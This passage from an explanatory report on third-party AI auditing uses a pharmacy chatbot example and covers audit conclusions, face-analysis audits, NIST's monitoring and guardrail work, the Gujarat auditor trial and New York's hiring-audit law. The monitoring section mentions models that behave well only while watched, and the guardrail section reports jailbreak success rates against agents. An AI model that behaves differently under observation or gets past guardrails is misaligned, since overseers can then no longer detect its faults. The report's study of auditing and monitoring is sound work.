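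The chain should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, such as a wrong version number, but it shouldn't be able to edit the conclusion. If the chain disagrees with a finding, the auditor can print its reply alongside. After each deadline, she should retest with new questions, because the chain may have fixed only the answers she reported.

### Clean, qualified and adverse conclusions

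The four standard opinions in financial auditing carry over to AI fairly well. An accountant chooses among them by asking whether she found a failure or only lacked evidence, and whether the problem affects one part of the accounts or the whole.

In a clean conclusion, the auditor would state that the chatbot met every criterion for the version and period tested. If the chatbot met the overall limit but exceeded the one for children's doses, she would qualify her conclusion by naming that exception. She would also qualify it if the chain had let her test everything except the Spanish version. If she found dangerous answers across many medicines and age groups, she would give an adverse conclusion, stating that the chatbot did not meet the criteria.

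The auditor should decline to give a conclusion when missing evidence undermines the whole audit. For example, the chain might refuse to confirm that she tested the same chatbot its customers use, or it might keep changing the chatbot during the test. She should also decline if her test was too small to distinguish a pass from a failure, as it was with only 300 scenarios.

A company that expects an adverse conclusion has a reason to withhold evidence, because a disclaimer looks better. The auditor can reduce that incentive by stating what evidence was withheld and who refused to provide it, and by reporting the failures she found. If the chain cuts off her access after she has found enough dangerous answers to show that the rate exceeds the limit, she should still give an adverse conclusion.

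These forms work best when thresholds are clear. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but found the company's case for that conclusion inadequate, and neither "clean" nor "adverse" describes that result well.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that a published audit can change products comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Overall, the services misclassified 6 to 12 percent of the people, but IBM's service misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men.

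The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published them with the names about seven weeks later. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
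|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | no data | 31.4% | no data | 0.0% | no data | 8.7% |
| Kairos | no data | 22.5% | no data | 0.0% | no data | 6.6% |

All three audited companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs, so the audit very probably contributed. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals.

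The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited evidence because the researchers had not tested their services in 2017, so those may have improved too, and because two companies make a very small control group. The improvement was also only in guessing someone's gender, which is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. When NIST tested 189 algorithms on that second task in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

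IBM's own figures show why a report must describe its methods. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99 percent. All these results are too old to be a guide to today's products, and IBM left the face recognition market in 2020.

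### Why many audits change nothing

Few audits have had such visible effects. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They found that only some audits led to accountability, meaning consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. Raji is a co-author, so the finding does not come from opponents of auditing.

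Their explanation is mainly about who conducts audits and for whom. Academics usually aim to publish a paper and seldom demand a specific change or involve the people affected. Only 14 percent of abstracts for audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability". Outside auditors also struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them. Consultants get better access, but they work for the companies they examine and often keep the results confidential.

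Academic audits tended to have the most visible effects when the researchers publicly named the company and journalists, activists or regulators took up the findings. Legal pressure from Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, also helped to stop an algorithm the UK government used to sort visa applications and to reverse the use of another that set school-leavers' exam grades.

Birhane and colleagues relied on published documents, so they could not distinguish an audit that changed nothing from one that led a company to fix a fault quietly. They also acknowledge that the effects of academic audits often appear only gradually. Their review does not establish that publicity causes change, since journalists may tend to cover faults that companies would have had to fix anyway. Still, an auditor who reports to nobody with the power or the motive to act will probably achieve little.

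### Publishing the report or sending it to a regulator

A regulator with legal powers can order repairs. The auditor can also give it the exact prompts, trade secrets and customer records that she couldn't publish. But the public can't tell whether the regulator acted, and an understaffed agency may never read the report properly.

Secrecy also makes "audit-washing" easier. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes this as powerful interests using audits to appear accountable without being accountable. If only the regulator can read the report, the pharmacy chain can advertise that its chatbot "passed an independent audit" and leave out the exception for children's doses.

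If the auditor publishes all the findings, customers can go elsewhere, other companies can look for the same fault, and other auditors can spot mistakes. The main danger is that readers could use some findings as instructions. If the auditor published the six messages that made the chatbot state a lethal dose, anyone could copy them, perhaps into other chatbots built on the same model. Companies that take part voluntarily may also refuse the next audit.

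These are good reasons to withhold part of a report, but seldom all of it. The auditor could immediately publish her criteria, the version of the system she tested, the access she had, her conclusion, the number of findings at each level of severity and the repair deadlines. The regulator would receive the full report. She could publish the remaining technical details after the repair or after a fixed period, as security researchers do with software flaws, often allowing 90 days for a repair.

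A fixed deadline for publishing audit findings is harder to justify for AI, because a developer may be unable to remove a fault without retraining the model. If an auditor published the prompts that trigger the fault before it was fixed, she would put customers at risk. A regulator could instead extend the deadline or order the company using the model to switch off the affected feature.

### When an audit goes out of date

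Even an excellent report may be out of date once the chatbot changes, and the change can be smaller than a new underlying model. For example, the chain might shorten the chatbot's instructions and lose the line about asking for a child's age, or it might let the chatbot look up prescriptions, which creates new ways to leak private data.

The users can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If the chain introduces it in care homes, it will get many questions about people who take ten medicines at once, and the auditor's sample may have contained hardly any such questions.

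The report should therefore list the events that require a new audit, or at least a partial one. For the chatbot, sensible triggers would be:

- a new underlying model, or a new version of the old one
- a change to the instructions, filters or reference documents that could affect medical answers
- a new tool or permission, such as access to prescriptions
- a new language, purpose or group of users
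- a serious incident, or too many dangerous answers in live conversations
- a new attack that works on similar systems
- new dosing guidance or a new law that changes the criteria
- a fixed period, perhaps a year, without any of these events

The auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit each time. After a change to the instructions, she may only need to rerun the dosing test, whereas a new tool could cause kinds of harm she never considered. Small changes can also add up. If the chain compares each version only with the previous one, it could make twenty minor edits without triggering an audit. It should compare each new version with the one the auditor tested.

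### Monitoring between audits

Some of these triggers work only if the chain monitors the chatbot while it is in use. The company usually does this itself, and the results can serve as evidence in the next audit.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing an update before release. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous answers to 1 in 200, the chatbot answers 10,000 dosing questions a day, and pharmacists check a random 100 of those answers each day. The pharmacists would need about six days for a 95 percent chance of seeing one dangerous answer, and by then customers would have received about 300 of them. A test of 3,000 independent questions would almost certainly have revealed the fault before release. But by monitoring real conversations, the chain can discover questions that nobody thought to put in the test.

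In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues describe how much is still unsettled. They reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in April and May 2025 for more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way.

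| Category | What the pharmacy chain might monitor | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether doses are still correct | Few verified answers to compare with live ones; no settled baselines or thresholds for action |
| Operations | Outages and slow replies | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the advice | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend; feedback mostly from unhappy users |
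| Security | Attempts to obtain lethal doses | Models that may behave well only while someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the advice follows pharmacy law | Rules that change and differ between places; little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers stop seeing doctors | No settled measures of benefit; harms spread too thinly to show up as incidents |

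Other problems affect all six categories. Participants said that monitoring lacked standards and that it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The evidence is also split between companies. The pharmacy chain can read its customers' conversations but may not know what the developer changed in the model, and the developer may never see those conversations. Companies have little incentive to disclose incidents. Monitoring is also expensive and can intrude on users' privacy.

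AI 800-4 lists problems, including how to decide what should trigger a re-evaluation, but gives no instructions for solving them. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors, because that category had the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. This is plausible, but a count of remarks doesn't show which problems cause the most harm.

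### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. NIST describes it as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, but the theorem is narrower than that description.

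In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. He assumes a fixed policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, with no limit on computing power or prompt length. He also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify.

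The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Now imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. It needs a fixed amount of code, *c* bits, plus enough bits to write down the number *n*:

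length of the search program ≈ *c* + log₂ *n*

If *c* is 100,000 and *n* is 1 million, the program has only about 100,020 bits. If it finished, it would output a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the search never finishes. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev uses the same argument for systems that limit prompt length.

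The theorem doesn't support his inference that some hostile prompts will get past any policy. The unverifiable statements are about the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and they involve prompts the policy already blocks. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a chatbot could give fixed, approved answers to 500 exact questions and refuse everything else. Its rules would be finite, and no wording could get around them, though customers would find it much less useful.

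Experience gives a better reason to keep working on guardrails. People can disguise a harmful request in endless ways. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which only about 3 percent of attacks on AI agents succeeded, but nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. He recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof doesn't show how often a company must update its guardrails to achieve this, or whether it can.

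An auditor of an open-ended chatbot should therefore avoid the criterion that no prompt can ever make it state a lethal dose, because she could never confirm this by testing. She can report how many people attacked the chatbot, for how long and with what access. She can also check in the chain's records how quickly the chain responded to the last successful attack.

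## Choosing an auditor who is competent and independent

The pharmacy chain will usually choose its own auditor, pay her and decide whether to hire her again. If she gives an adverse conclusion, the chain can look for someone more lenient next year, and other companies may avoid her too. She therefore has a reason to go easy on the chain even if nobody asks her to. Even a chain that wants a rigorous audit can't easily tell which auditors are good.

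### Fees, jobs and future access

Credit ratings show how much it can matter who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

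An AI developer can also weaken an auditor's independence by offering a job. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI evaluation organisations. He argues that the rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator is evaluating a developer's model when his sister, who works for the developer, offers him a job at four times his salary.

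The Forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and a waiting period between working for a developer and evaluating it. Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to address. As Bak-Coleman points out, an evaluator may worry that a developer won't invite it back after a critical report, and the rules can't prevent this. An organisation with other work has less to fear. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence.

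Auditors may also have to judge their own earlier work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them, and so would be criticising its own advice if it found a fault.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the trial hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

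Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information, although its rules looked strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in relevant sciences, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

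Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
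- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two systems.

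| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of soot and dust readings exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

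About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of those against plants just above it.

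Because they tested the four parts together, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

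### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors were already certified, held relevant degrees and could serve the same client only for a limited time. Many still filed false reports, so licensing AI auditors would probably not be enough by itself. The trial also suggests that auditors with a conflict of interest can report honestly if their incentives change.

Back-checks would work well for the pharmacy chatbot. Suppose an auditor reports no dangerous answers, and a second team asks 300 new questions from the same population. If the true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 100, the second team has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 1 in 500, which is still twice the limit, the chance is only 45 percent. A small back-check can therefore expose an auditor who skipped the test or ignored obvious failures, but it could easily miss one who made the results look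 slightly better than they were.

An accuracy bonus would be harder to design for AI audits, because two honest teams could get different results from the same test. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 tries on average, and each team tests it 3,000 times, one team might see no dangerous answers and the other six. The problem is worse for judgements such as whether a developer has made a good case that its models are safe. No standard instrument exists for assessing that, and auditors paid more for agreeing with a second team might learn to guess its opinion.

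Random assignment requires many auditors who can replace one another. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were active, but far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model. A new auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems and earn enough trust to see confidential information. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, yet about three in ten plants in the trial filed no audit report in a given year. A developer bound only by a voluntary promise could easily leave such a scheme if it disliked its assigned auditor. Central payment would not stop an auditor from worrying about future access unless someone other than the developer controlled access too.

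### The skills an audit team needs

The chatbot audit needs a pharmacist to judge the answers, a statistician to design the sample, and an engineer who understands language models and the software around them. It also needs a security tester to attack the chatbot, someone experienced in tracing approvals through company records, and perhaps a lawyer who knows pharmacy and privacy rules. The lead auditor must know enough about each field to notice when an expert's conclusion depends on something nobody has checked.

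Few firms employ all the specialists an AI audit requires. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals have experience with governance, controls and evidence. An audit needs both, but in her view neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. AI developers also compete with audit firms for engineers and can usually pay them more.

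The expertise an auditor needs also depends on the product and its users. A firm with an excellent team for pharmacy chatbots may have nobody who understands recruitment. The evaluation specialist Rumman Chowdhury notes in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that marketing a product to under-18s instead of adults can completely change how it needs to be evaluated. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI.

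For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards, and that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited. Their survey came before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about who can audit today's general-purpose models.

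Later reports describe similar gaps. In March 2024, NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements* quoted a warning of a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible AI experts and the supply, and called for more investment in training. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that AI assurance was fragmented and largely ad hoc. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, wants policymakers to prioritize a framework of the skills that assurance providers need.

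For now, a buyer will often do best with a team drawn from several organisations. One firm should lead and take responsibility for the conclusion, and the report should list who did each part. The buyer then has to check more people for conflicts of interest, including specialists who join for only a few days.

Competence and independence can also conflict. Many people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. An audit firm that excluded all of them would lose some of its most capable staff. It could instead keep former employees off audits of their old employer for, say, two years and make them sell their shares before auditing any developer. The sale matters even if they audit only rival developers, because someone who still owns shares in one company could profit from a harsh report on another.

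### Four ways to vouch for an auditor

A pharmacy chain can't test an auditor's knowledge of statistics or find out about all her business relationships, so it needs someone else to vouch for her, or at least a market in which bad auditors lose customers. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has compared these approaches for AI audits.

| Approach | Cost | Risk of capture | Effect on supply |
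|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rules | Low: membership, training and exams | High if members write the rules and judge one another | Small |
| Accreditation | Moderate: fees, inspections and record-keeping, repeated regularly | Moderate: the accreditor earns fees from the firms it checks, and the industry helps to write the standards | Favours larger firms |
| State licensing | High: a licensing board, exams and investigators | Moderate to high: established firms may lobby to keep out rivals, and politicians may interfere | Largest reduction, especially at first |
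| Open competition | Low for auditors, but buyers must judge quality themselves | No official body to capture, but clients can reward leniency | Easiest entry, though cheap audits may drive out careful ones |

Professional bodies can introduce rules quickly and can discipline or expel members who break them. Their fees can also be small compared with the price of an audit. The engineering association IEEE, for example, charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence in its AI ethics certification scheme. In EY's *AI assessments enhancing confidence in AI*, Helen Brand, head of the accountancy body ACCA, argues that professionals with the right skills and ethical foundation should lead AI assessments. EY sells assurance and ACCA represents accountants, so both would benefit if companies took her advice. The weakness of professional rules is that evaluators have little reason to adopt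 restrictions that would exclude many of them, as the AI Evaluator Forum's rules show.

Accreditation adds an outside check on the audit firm. For certificates in AI management, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including requirements on the audit team's competence and how much time an audit needs. A national accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and staff records and watches some of its audits. The general rules also bar certifiers from selling management-system consultancy, which addresses the conflict in Desai's example. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Because ISO/IEC 42006 concerns audits of management systems, a certifier could also meet it without being able to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers.

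Much of the support for accreditation comes from businesses that would profit from it, including Desai's firm. According to IAF, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, formed the AIQI Consortium, which promotes standards and accreditation for AI. These supporters have relevant experience from other industries, but a small research group that finds serious faults in models might struggle to afford the paperwork they recommend.

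Licensing is the only one of the four that can stop an incompetent auditor from working. US financial auditing moved closer to it in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put auditors of public companies under a non-profit corporation that decides who may do such audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Duflo and colleagues note that the Act left this out. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Some of the plans in CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) would license AI auditors. A licensing board would have trouble writing an exam today, because experts don't agree on the method it should test.

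Open competition works best when whoever chooses the auditor wants the truth. An insurer that would have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes has good reason to hire someone strict, while the pharmacy chain may only want a certificate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old system, but this wasn't enough to keep most reports honest. They add that auditors should have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with a few large firms, but that recent US history shows this doesn't reliably work without regulation.

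A buyer can combine these approaches. Accreditation is a reasonable test of whether a firm is competent enough to bid, but the firm's honesty depends more on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone repeats its work.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organisation, proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit audit firms, put them under direct government oversight and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

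The proposal's assignment and shared funding resemble the Gujarat reform, so it has better evidence behind it than a plan based on credentials alone. Its four main recommendations don't include back-checks, but government oversight could provide them. The opt-in design is a larger weakness because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless its customers, insurers or the law require it to join.

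Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They therefore want Congress to make sure agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But if politicians can pressure an agency that tests models, they could also pressure a clearinghouse, for example over which firms it accredits and which developer gets the strictest auditor.

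A private fund could begin sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a shared fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Having a non-profit run it would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a record of successful red-teaming and strong internal security to qualify. The fund would make small assessors less dependent on any one developer, though they would still depend on the industry if developers could stop contributing at any time.

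An honest and competent auditor may still be assigned to check the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), also published in September, by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, previously led work on responsible AI at Meta. In November she argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

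A clearinghouse would therefore need some control over what auditors examine. Otherwise the pharmacy chain could still limit an excellent auditor to adult doses.

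## What happened where audits were required by law

A law can settle what auditors examine and stop companies from opting out. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which requires audits of software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. The European Union tried it with the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws took effect before auditors had agreed on methods.

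### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified the people the tool assesses.

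Suppose the pharmacy chain uses software to score applicants for jobs in its New York shops. The chain has to arrange the audit, rather than the software's vendor, because the city can regulate local employers but has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The law covers the software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the chain relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If managers give the score slightly less weight than the interview, the chain needs no audit, but a rival that gives the same software's score the most weight does.

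The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but she doesn't need a licence or any particular qualification. She calculates how applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities fared, including combinations such as Asian women. The law doesn't require her to examine age or disability. The chain then posts a summary on its website. Applicants may ask for a different form of assessment, but the chain doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

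Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for failing to audit the software, publish the results or give the required notice. The chain could publish very poor results and keep using the software without breaking the law, although it might break other laws against discrimination.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

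impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. A higher ratio favours the employer but doesn't protect it from a discrimination claim.

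The women's ratio in this example falls exactly on the line, but it is also very uncertain. If the auditor treats these applicants as a sample, she can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval from the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(0.6/40 + 0.5/100) ≈ 0.141

interval = 0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.141) ≈ 0.61 to 1.06

The data are therefore compatible with software that selects women and men at the same rate and with software that selects women at little more than 60 percent of the men's rate. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.73 to 0.87. The auditor could then be confident that women were selected at a lower rate than men, but could not tell whether the true ratio was above or below 0.80.

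The ratio also doesn't show why the groups differ. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question under US civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces that law in workplaces. To answer that question, an auditor would have to compare applicants' scores with job performance, a comparison Local Law 144 doesn't require.

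Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor has to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, it interviews 14 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

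### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how easily an applicant could find the audits in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of jobs, such as warehouse work.

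The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably had no such software, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't find it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

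The published results looked good. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But employers with bad results had a strong reason not to publish them. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt an EEOC investigation. At the top rate, a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 would cost $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. This doesn't prove that others withheld bad audits, but auditors have said that some clients did.

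### How auditors interpreted the law

Those auditors were among the 16 auditors and other experts whom Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the aims of the law but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Several thought an independent auditor should give no advice, while another said she needed to work closely with clients to get data good enough to audit. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent.

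Getting data was often the hardest part. The law requires the employer to have the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data and has no legal duty to share it. Confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access too. DCWP gave little guidance on which applicants to include, and one auditor said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that would "give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also let an employer leave out whole periods of past data if it discloses the omission.

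Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The rules forbid auditors to guess, but interviewees said that some still inferred race and sex from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is female. An impact ratio based on that assumption would not measure how the software treated men and women.

Even the prescribed calculation caused disagreement. In most discrimination studies, analysts decide which groups to compare before they look at the data. Under Local Law 144, auditors instead compare each group with whichever has the highest selection rate. One auditor said this undermined the statistical test and made it easier to select a reassuring comparison. DCWP's method lets auditors detect a disadvantage to any group, including one that nobody expected. But the highest of several uncertain rates is often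 high partly by chance, especially if the group is small, and this makes the other groups' ratios look worse.

### What the published audits contained

The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

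In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is far higher than Wright and colleagues' nine out of 386 (2.3 percent), but much of the difference may come from the number of ratios in each audit. The audits use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, so a complete one has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 percent of complete audits would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough comparison, because ratios within an audit aren't independent and many audits leave some out. It still shows why a reader shouldn't treat one low ratio among 23 as proof of discrimination, or a high average as proof of fairness.

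Missing information about applicants was a larger problem, affecting 83 percent of the audits. In several, the applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the results. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.20.

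Using this method, the researchers found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent. Under either assumption, many of the published ratios are much less certain than they look.

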